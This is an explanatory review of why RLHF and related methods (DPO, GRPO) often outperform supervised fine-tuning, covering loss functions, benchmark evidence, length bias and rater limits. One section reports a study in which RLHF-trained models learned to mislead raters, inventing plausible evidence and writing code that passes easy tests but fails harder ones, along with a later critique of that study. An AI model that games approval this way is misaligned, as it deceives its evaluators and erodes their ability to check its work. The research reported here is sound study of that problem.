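# Why reinforcement learning from feedback outperforms supervised fine-tuning: the competing explanations

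## The two ways of training and how they differ

A large language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues passages well but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about other capitals. Developers therefore train the model further, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect examples of good responses and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning from feedback, they let the model write its own responses, have a person or a program judge them, and adjust the model to make favorably judged responses more likely. When people do the judging, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

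Developers usually run SFT first and then reinforcement learning, and the model is usually better after the second stage. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early example from OpenAI, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Raters compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and they preferred the feedback-trained model's summaries more often than those of a supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the approach to general instructions with InstructGPT, and OpenAI then used nearly the same methods for ChatGPT. Few researchers now doubt that feedback helps, but they disagree about which of the differences between SFT and RLHF explain the improvement, because many things change at once.

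Both kinds of training adjust the same policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that gives a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ is the network's parameters. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. In robotics or games, a policy acts, the world changes, and the policy acts again. Lambert explains that the usual set-up for language models is simpler because the prompt comes from a dataset, the whole response counts as one action, and the episode ends there.

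### One post, two routes

In one of the Reddit posts in the study by Stiennon and colleagues, a 20-year-old man says he is nervous about his first ever date the next day and asks for tips. He met the girl at a festival, and they will cycle for half an hour to the beach. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens for someone who will not see it.

On the SFT route somebody has to write the summary. Here the poster did so himself: "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", followed by a question about what to bring and what to do. That text is the demonstration, and the SFT loss is

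$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

At each position $t$, the model reads the post and the first $t-1$ tokens of the poster's summary, then assigns a probability to the token the poster wrote next. This adds 0.69 to the loss if the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 if it is 0.01. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss.

This loss does not measure how good a summary is. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym from the demonstration, and that it trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Quality can even improve while the loss gets worse. Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 passes over the data. Judged by loss on held-out demonstrations, the models overfitted after the first pass, yet raters preferred the output after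 more passes. In the nervous cyclist example, the supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters described a beach date with a girl he had met a few days earlier, but left out that it was his first date.

Training from feedback starts with the SFT model and a comparison. A labeler sees the post and two candidate summaries, such as the supervised one just described and another sample that does mention the first date. She picks the better summary without writing one herself.

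From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and a whole response and puts out a single score $r(x,y)$. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its last layer with one that produces a number. The fitting rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between the two. With $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss is

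$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The reward model's scores for two summaries imply a probability that the labeler would choose the one she did, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal (a probability of one half), 0.13 when the preferred summary scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. The data are noisy, since Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other on only about 73% of comparisons.

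In the last step people take no part. The policy writes fresh summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, here the SFT model. For a single response, the penalty is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a summary that has become 150 times more likely than it was under the SFT model loses about $5\beta$ from its score. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from settling on one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those the reward model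 was trained on.

REINFORCE is the simplest algorithm for this job. It samples a response, works out the penalised score $R$, subtracts a baseline $b$, and changes the parameters in proportion to

$$(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient in this expression is the direction of an SFT step on the response $y$. REINFORCE is therefore SFT on the model's own sample, multiplied by how much better than expected the sample turned out. The baseline is usually the average reward of the batch. If that average is 1.0, a summary that scores 1.8 gets a weight of 0.8 and becomes more likely, while one that scores 0.4 gets a weight of −0.6 and becomes less likely. Lambert shows that a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces its noise. It does change the update from each sample, because without a baseline, if all scores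 were positive, every sampled response would be made more likely, with a larger push for those that scored higher.

Both OpenAI projects used a more complex relative of REINFORCE called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which learns its baseline with an additional network and limits how much one batch can change the policy. After this training, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summary of the beach post mentioned the first date, the cycling and the nerves. This one post is only an illustration, and Stiennon and colleagues chose it because it was short.

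### Two variants: DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same comparisons and does without the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a known fact about the KL-penalised objective, namely that the best possible policy for a reward $r$ has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

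where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry loss needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. With $s(y)$ standing for the value of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at the response $y$, it reads

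$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big).$$

This is the reward-model loss, except that a response's score is now $\beta$ times how much more likely the response has become since training began. Each update pushes up the probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the other, with more force on pairs that the policy still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

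Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps the sampling and simplifies the baseline. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, and each response receives the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the response then gets that same score. Suppose the model tries a mathematics problem 64 times, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If half the attempts succeed, correct ones score +1 and wrong ones −1. If only one succeeds, it scores about +7.9 and each of the 63 failures scores about −0.13. If all succeed or all fail, every score is zero and only the KL penalty contributes to the update from that problem.

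### What changes in the move from SFT to RLHF

*DeepSeekMath* writes all these updates in one form, multiplying the gradient of each response's log-probability by a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1. A survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and writes SFT as reinforcement learning with an odd reward. The reward is zero unless a sampled response matches the demonstration word for word. If it matches, the reward is one divided by the response's probability, which is very large when the demonstration was unlikely. If SFT fits into the same formula, the explanation has to lie less in the name of the algorithm than in where the responses come from, where the coefficients come from, and what people contributed to either. The table lists these differences and the explanation that builds on each.

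| What changes | SFT on demonstrations | RLHF | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Responses they write | Choices between responses | Judging advantage: raters recognise better responses than they can write |
| How much of it | About 13,000 prompts with demonstrations (Ouyang and colleagues) | 33,000 prompts with rankings, and 31,000 prompts with no human labels | Volume of cheap comparisons |
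| What stands between people and policy | Nothing | A reward model | Simple-verifier hypothesis: a network learns a scoring rule from less data than it needs to learn the behaviour |
| Who writes the training responses, and when | A person or another model, beforehand | The policy, during training | Training on the model's own samples |
| What text comes before each token in training | The demonstration's own prefix | The model's own prefix, flaws included | Exposure bias: SFT never practises continuing from the model's mistakes |
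| What happens to bad responses | They play no deliberate part | Their probability goes down | Negative gradient |
| What unit receives a verdict | Each token | The whole response | Whole-response scoring, which leaves open which tokens deserve the credit |

The figure in the volume row depends on whether one counts prompts or comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so 33,000 prompts yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, so the number of comparisons overstates the amount of independent information. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass.

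The row on what people supply describes the 2022 recipe better than later ones. Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped build in 2024, went through SFT on about a million examples, most of them from other language models such as GPT-4o. When a strong model writes the demonstrations, the limits of human writers cannot directly hold SFT back.

Two pairs of terms help explain the row on who writes the responses. Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, including people, other models and earlier versions of the policy. Preference training is offline when it uses a fixed set of comparisons, as DPO normally does, and online when it draws fresh samples from the policy and has a reward model score them.

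Online training in this sense does not require new human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised policies and only some from policies already under reinforcement learning, so the reward model learned mostly from text that the final policy did not write. Papers also use the terms differently. Stiennon and colleagues call their work "offline" because they sent comparisons to labelers in large batches, but it counts as online here because their policy trained on its own fresh samples.

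The changes in the table usually occur together, but they can be made separately. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts methods by whether they sample from the current policy and whether they lower the probability of any response. PPO and REINFORCE do both. DPO lowers the probability of some responses without sampling from the current policy, expert iteration samples repeatedly but trains only on the good responses, and SFT on the preferred response in each comparison does neither.

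### Three comparisons that people run together

The claim that reinforcement learning beats SFT can refer to three different experiments, and evidence from one often does not carry over to another.

Most discussions begin by comparing an SFT model with the same model after RLHF. The two differ in every row of the table, so a gap between them is compatible with every explanation. Because SFT learns from what people write and RLHF from what they judge, this is still the place to look for signs that people judge answers better than they write them, or that it helps that comparisons take less labour to collect. The usual version is unfair to SFT because the RLHF model has had all the same demonstrations and the comparisons as well. A clean test would spend the labour used on comparisons on further demonstrations for the SFT model.

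Offline and online training both learn from the same human comparisons. The offline policy trains on them directly, for instance with DPO, while the online policy trains on fresh samples scored by a reward model fitted to the comparisons. Both benefit from people's skill at judging responses and use the same number of human labels, so neither factor alone can explain a gap between them. The remaining possible explanations are the separate reward model, the fresh samples, and the policy's practice at continuing from its own prefixes. If the offline method is DPO, both methods also learn from judgments of whole responses and lower the probability of bad ones (the negative gradient). If it is SFT on the preferred responses, the negative gradient is another possible explanation.

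Tajwar and colleagues call it surprising that on-policy methods tend to beat offline supervised ones when both use the same data. In theory, with full coverage and unlimited computation, all the methods would arrive at the same policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) also reports a clear advantage for online methods, and finds that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data convincingly explains it. Larger policy networks did not appear to close the gap either. The offline policies in those experiments became good at identifying the preferred response in a pair but remained worse at writing good responses. This counts against the view that a model that can rank responses will therefore produce better ones. Lambert, however, reads the published results as putting DPO and its variants only slightly behind online methods,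 and thinks the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

Testing SFT against reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward is different again, because nobody compares responses. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, uses a program that returns 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the known answer and 0 if it is not, then trains the model on these rewards with GRPO. Because there are no raters and no learned reward model, this comparison can test on-policy sampling, exposure bias, the negative gradient and whole-response scoring, but not the judging advantage, the volume of human comparisons, or the claim that scoring rules are easier to learn than behaviour. A win for reinforcement learning here shows that it can outperform SFT without human judgement, but not how much human judgement contributed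 in summarisation or conversation, where no program can check the answer.

Some experiments combine features that these distinctions separate. *DeepSeekMath* started from an SFT model and applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions taken from the SFT data. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on the easier GSM8K problems. Because the SFT data already contained these questions, new questions cannot explain the gain. But the rewards came from a learned reward model trained on labels derived from checking answers. The experiment therefore still used a separate scoring network, which checking answers directly would have made unnecessary.

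## How large the measured advantage is, and what can inflate it

The belief that training on feedback works better than imitation rests largely on two human evaluations at OpenAI. Stiennon and colleagues asked paid labelers to choose between a model's summary of a Reddit post and the poster's own. Labelers preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters, and 43% of the time for a supervised model ten times that size. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply that labelers would prefer the smaller model's summaries in about 67% of direct comparisons between the two. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters to the posters' own about 70% of the time. They gave 45% of that model's summaries the top score on a seven-point scale, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and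 23% for the posters.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter SFT model on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's response 73.4 ± 2% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference.

Those older figures describe models from the GPT-3 period, whose SFT data came from Reddit users and about 40 contractors. Newer experiments mostly use tasks that a program can check, and their results range from a very large advantage for reinforcement learning to almost none. Part of that spread comes from how researchers measure the gap, because several things other than better training can widen it.

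### Raters and their tastes

The same contractors wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, ranked outputs for its reward model, and carried out the main evaluation. A model trained to please particular people should do well when those people grade it, even if other people don't like its outputs. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which this seems to have happened. The labelers thought the summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor.

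To check whether the result depended on the quirks of individual labelers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced no training data. Their preferences were much the same as the first group's. The researchers also trained reward models on data from four fifths of the labelers and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models were 69.6% accurate on the labelers left out of training and 72.4% accurate on those included. Individual quirks therefore explain little of the 73.4%. But the second group came from the same vendors as the first, and using new raters does not control for tastes that most people share.

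One such taste is a preference for longer answers. Stiennon and colleagues controlled for it with a logistic regression that predicts the labeler's choice from which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference at equal length. With this control, the rate at which labelers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' fell from about 70% to about 65%, and length explained about a third of the model's lead over the supervised model. However, the task capped summaries at 48 tokens, which left little room to win by writing more.

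Open-ended answers leave much more room for length to inflate the measured advantage. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preference data. On WebGPT, which contains long-form questions and human comparisons, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They grouped the answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared the SFT and PPO models within each group. The reward model's score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so only about 2% of the improvement came from anything other than length. The share that length didn't explain was 27% on a set of conversations (RLCD) and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the SFT answers were already close to the length limit.

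They then discarded the learned reward model and rewarded the policy only for coming close to a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|.$$

This policy beat the SFT model 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on the conversations. With the learned reward model, the rates were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges were language models instead of people, and they may also be biased toward longer answers.

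Yet a simple preference for length does not explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-rewarded policy's answers averaged 118 tokens. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the SFT model raised the average to 141 tokens, but these answers won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty stops the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it has to become more descriptive. If they are right, a reward with no information about quality can still produce most of a typical win over SFT, so the win alone does not show that the policy learned anything from the human comparisons.

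The advantage that remains after controlling for length varies by dataset. Rescaling the rewards by their running average and spread cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 128, and judges still preferred the shorter answers to ordinary PPO's 49% of the time. On the conversations, the same change cut the average from 94 tokens to 82, but the shorter answers won only 41% of the time against ordinary PPO, hardly better than the SFT model's 37%. Reward models also lose accuracy when length is no longer a clue. After Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT training pairs for length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance.

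### Errors that convince

Raters can also approve of a wrong answer because they miss the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes this more common. They used PPO to further train two SFT models with about 7 billion parameters each, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to human judgments of this task and one to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how their raters checked code.

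The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or electronics. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing which model had produced each output, and they earned more for correct judgments. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, which they could run. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while correctness barely changed.

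| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, SFT → RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' own tests but failed harder ones. The conditions made the raters easy to mislead. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in the three minutes the raters had, so they had to rely on the model's argument. Even when judging the model before RLHF, the raters were wrong on over 40%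 of questions with only two possible answers.

The size of these effects is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one experiment, they found no support for the original claim. A commenter on the forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen maintains the set-up was realistic. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. The error rates in the table are therefore poor estimates of what happens in ordinary RLHF, but the measurement problem the original study describes is real.

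Scoring correctness against answers that the raters never see corrects this problem, and it removes nearly all of the apparent improvement in Wen and colleagues' models. When they used correctness as the reward, correctness improved, and the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem is probably smaller for summaries of short Reddit posts, because a labeler can check the summary against the post. Most of InstructGPT's prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, which have no answer key, so nobody can fully check the 73.4% figure this way.

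### Supervised baselines that could have been better

The gap also widens when the SFT model is worse than it needs to be. Stiennon and colleagues trained their supervised models to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. They decided it would be too expensive to have labelers spend as much time writing demonstrations as making comparisons. Their result therefore mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of mediocre examples, and adjusting the figures afterward can't separate the two.

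Ouyang and colleagues used a stronger SFT baseline. Contractors wrote demonstrations to train it, and the researchers chose the version that the reward model scored highest. They also fine-tuned two other GPT-3 models, each on about a million examples from a public collection of language tasks, FLAN or T0. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. If either had been the only SFT baseline, RLHF's advantage would have looked larger, even though both had been trained on far more examples than the main baseline.

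Unequal tuning can also inflate the measured advantage. *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) used the same demonstrations to train one model by imitation (SFT) and another by reinforcement learning. The second model wrote its own responses and was rewarded for how similar in meaning they were to the demonstrations, as measured by another network. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.3% of comparisons after this form of reinforcement learning and 21.0% after SFT. Learning from human comparisons cannot explain the gap, since neither model was trained on them.

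But the researchers tuned the learning rate for reinforcement learning and used a single rate for SFT on every model. With another set of demonstrations, SFT lowered the same Qwen model's score on competition mathematics from 25.0% to 20.0%, which suggests that the data or the settings did not suit the model. SFT still did better on HumanEval, a programming test, where it scored 65.2% and the better of two versions of the reinforcement-learning method scored 62.8%.

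### How the gap stands now

When a program checks the answers, human taste no longer affects the scores, and the main worry is the quality of the SFT baseline. The best-known study of this kind is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025). It trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. In a navigation task, it follows directions through city streets. The researchers then tested the model with changed rules or images. For instance, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and had to answer with "left" and "right" in the test. SFT and reinforcement learning started from the same SFT checkpoint and used equal amounts of computation.

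| What changed in the test | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Form of directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Form of directions, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

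In every row, further SFT made the model worse. The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept giving compass directions when the instructions asked for "left" and "right", not that it had forgotten how to navigate. Chu and colleagues ran ten more SFT experiments on the image version of the card game, varying the learning rate and which parts of the network were trained. None improved as reinforcement learning did, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the gap on that task.

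The advantage also depended on the training set-up and the starting model. During reinforcement learning, the model could revise its answer several times after messages from the checking program. In the text card game, training with up to ten rounds of checking raised the score under the new rules by 5.99 points, compared with only 0.48 points for one round with the same computation. Reinforcement learning failed completely when it started from the base model, whose rambling output the program could not score. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had already been through too much SFT.

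Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, replied that comparisons of this kind give SFT too little data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks, where GRPO raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem roughly matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks. GRPO, however, had sampled eight solutions per problem. When they gave SFT as many correct solutions as the GRPO run had produced, about 39,000, it came close to GRPO on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number of samples, SFT matched GRPO. SFT did better than GRPO when trained on the same quantity of data, with 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B.

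Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of scale partly to rare solution methods, which a small dataset leaves out. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers a data-based explanation, for models that handle images, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow the gap between SFT and RL.

The reply shows that imitation alone does not stop a model from generalising. But most of the best dataset came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment does not show that SFT could have achieved the same result without it. The tests also measure more than reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the GRPO model 45.7%, and a model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. Guessing would score around 10%, so the 1.1% suggests that the automatic grader could not find an answer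 in most of the responses. Some of the gap in "general reasoning" therefore probably comes from how the answers were formatted.

SFT has its largest lead over RL in a study of fault diagnosis. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, built 1,877 artificial problems in which a model must diagnose a faulty training run on graphics processors (GPUs). A program scores each answer out of 1, with partial credit. On the hard problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.309 before training and 0.828 after SFT on 1,200 demonstrations. Running GRPO after SFT brought the score to 0.830, while GRPO without SFT reached only 0.325.

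Before the main run, Sagtani and Garg specified the kinds of problem they would use to measure GRPO's contribution. On those problems, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the data are compatible with no gain. On problems with unfamiliar wording and variants, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68. Comparing the model trained on demonstrations and then with GRPO to the untrained model would have shown a gain of nearly 52 points on these unfamiliar problems, almost all of it due to the demonstrations.

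GRPO had little to learn from after SFT. On 95 of the 160 hard problems the SFT model had not fully solved, its three test answers all earned the same score. Equal scores within a group give GRPO no signal, so it cannot correct a mistake the model makes every time. Sagtani and Garg suggest this as a likely mechanism but have not tested it directly.

GRPO ran for only 60 steps, on one small model with one random seed, so the intervals do not include the variation between training runs. A longer run or a larger model might give a different result. The demonstrations were the exact solutions from the program that generated the problems, which makes them as good as demonstrations can be. People who write demonstrations by hand make mistakes and leave things out, which gives later training more to correct.

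## The claim that raters judge better than they write

The most familiar explanation for RLHF's lead is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Lambert's *Preference Data* calls this a core intuition and says it holds for models too. If so, developers get more useful data by asking people to compare answers than to write them.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) build on this intuition in *LLAMA 2*, their paper on Meta's chat model of that name. Many of them initially favoured SFT because demonstrations give a denser signal, but they came to prefer RLHF. They argue that even skilled annotators write unevenly, and that an SFT model learns the whole range, including the worst of it. Annotators are arguably more consistent when they compare two responses, so a reward model quickly learns to give the worst ones low scores. More boldly,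 they claim that the writing ability of the best annotators caps an SFT model, while a model trained with RLHF can produce responses that those annotators would never have written but can still judge, just as people who cannot paint can criticise a painting.

These two claims ask different things of raters. To weed out the worst responses, raters only have to recognise bad writing, and the result is a model that writes like a good annotator on a good day. Getting past the best annotators takes a longer argument:

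1. An imitator can do no better than the people it imitates.
2. Those people can rank responses that are better than any they could write.
3. The model sometimes samples such responses.
4. Training on the rankings makes such responses common.

Touvron and colleagues offer the conclusion as a conjecture, and the premises vary a good deal in how well they hold up.

### Imitators that beat their demonstrators

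Suppose $k$ people answer the same prompts, and person $i$ gives the response $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A model that fits their pooled answers perfectly learns the average of these distributions, $\bar f$. With $R$ for expected quality,

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

With ordinary sampling, the model is only as good as the average demonstrator. This limit is lower than the one Touvron and colleagues describe. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a model can sometimes exceed it if the developer lowers the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest options. At temperatures near zero, the model nearly always takes the likeliest option, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

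Suppose each demonstrator answers a question correctly 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of many different mistakes. A model that imitates them gives the right answer 40% of the time under ordinary sampling. At temperature zero it gives the right answer every time, because that answer is the most common one. If the demonstrators instead all make the same mistake the other 60% of the time, that mistake is the most common answer, and the model is always wrong at temperature zero.

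Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, leaving out players above a chosen rating. With the temperature close to zero, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a stronger player who makes random blunders, and that a vote removes those blunders. They suggest that 1500-rated players choose less varied moves, so a vote corrects less.

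Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, got a larger effect with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts, each correct on only 20% of the facts, and fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on what these experts wrote. At temperature zero, it completed over 80% of the facts correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design, which real people's errors rarely are. But Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. If people write mostly about what they know, the model learns each subject from those who understand it. It may also combine a fact from one person with a fact from another to answer a question that neither could.

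It is unclear how much of this carries over to open-ended writing. Many chess players choose the same move, so their choices can be treated as votes, but two annotators almost never write the same summary. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried three temperatures for their supervised models. The 6-billion-parameter model summarised books best at 0.6, the highest of the three, and the 175-billion-parameter model did about equally well at all of them. Lowering the temperature, which favours likelier words, did not help either model.

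The first premise is therefore false as a general rule, but a weaker version still stands. Voting cannot remove an error that most demonstrators share. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

The premise also assumes that people write the demonstrations. According to Lambert, the human data that developers buy today, apart from preferences, is mainly prompts and tasks at the limit of what models can do. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) show how much the choice of demonstrator can matter. They fine-tuned several open models on answers from GPT-3.5, then trained them with DPO on comparisons made by the stronger GPT-4. The DPO step often raised the models' win rates by more than 10 percentage points. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well or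 better for every model they tried, which suggests that feedback had helped largely by making up for a weak demonstrator.

### Can people rank what they could not write?

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 newly published books, and the two readers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of two model-written summaries was better. But agreement can come from shared tastes or shared mistakes, so it does not show that either reader could correctly rank summaries better than any they could write.

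In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) devised a way to measure producing and judging answers on the same scale, although they applied it to models rather than human raters. They trained each model by SFT to answer a question, judge whether an answer contains a flaw, and write a critique that points out the flaw. Because one network learned all three tasks, any knowledge it used for answering should also have been available for judging. They measured each ability by the answer it led to.

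| Ability | Answer that counts |
|---|---|
| Generation (G) | A single sample from the model |
| Discrimination (D) | The one of two samples that the model considers less likely to be flawed |
| Critique (C) | The one of two samples that comes off better after the model criticises both and a person judges how valid and severe each criticism is |

The chosen answer is then compared with the first of the two samples, and a tie counts as half a win. Generation scores 50% by definition. A perfect selector scores 75%, because it ties when the first sample is better, which happens half the time, and wins otherwise. The generator–discriminator gap is D minus G, and the other gaps are calculated the same way. Since both samples answer the same question, recognizing that a question is hard doesn't raise a model's score.

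The main task was to summarise what a passage says about a given topic, with people as the final judges. Saunders and colleagues added simpler tasks that a program could check, such as adding six-digit numbers. Discrimination beat generation on nearly all of these, as they expected. The exceptions were tasks that a model could not do at all, because even a good judge gains nothing by choosing between two hopeless answers.

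Saunders and colleagues also expected discrimination to do at least as well as critique, since a model may detect a flaw that it cannot put into words. This held for the summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. But critique did better on addition, on a task called Alphabetize and on RACE, a reading test. They suspect that their method caused this, because a person or a program checked every critique. The critic could therefore raise doubtful objections and have the wrong ones rejected, while the discriminator had no such help.

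The gap between generation and discrimination shows that judgment can improve a writer's output, but not that the judge couldn't have written something better. D exceeds G as long as the model chooses between two samples better than chance. A chess master who picks the better of two beginners' moves would produce the same gap, even though she could have played a better move than either.
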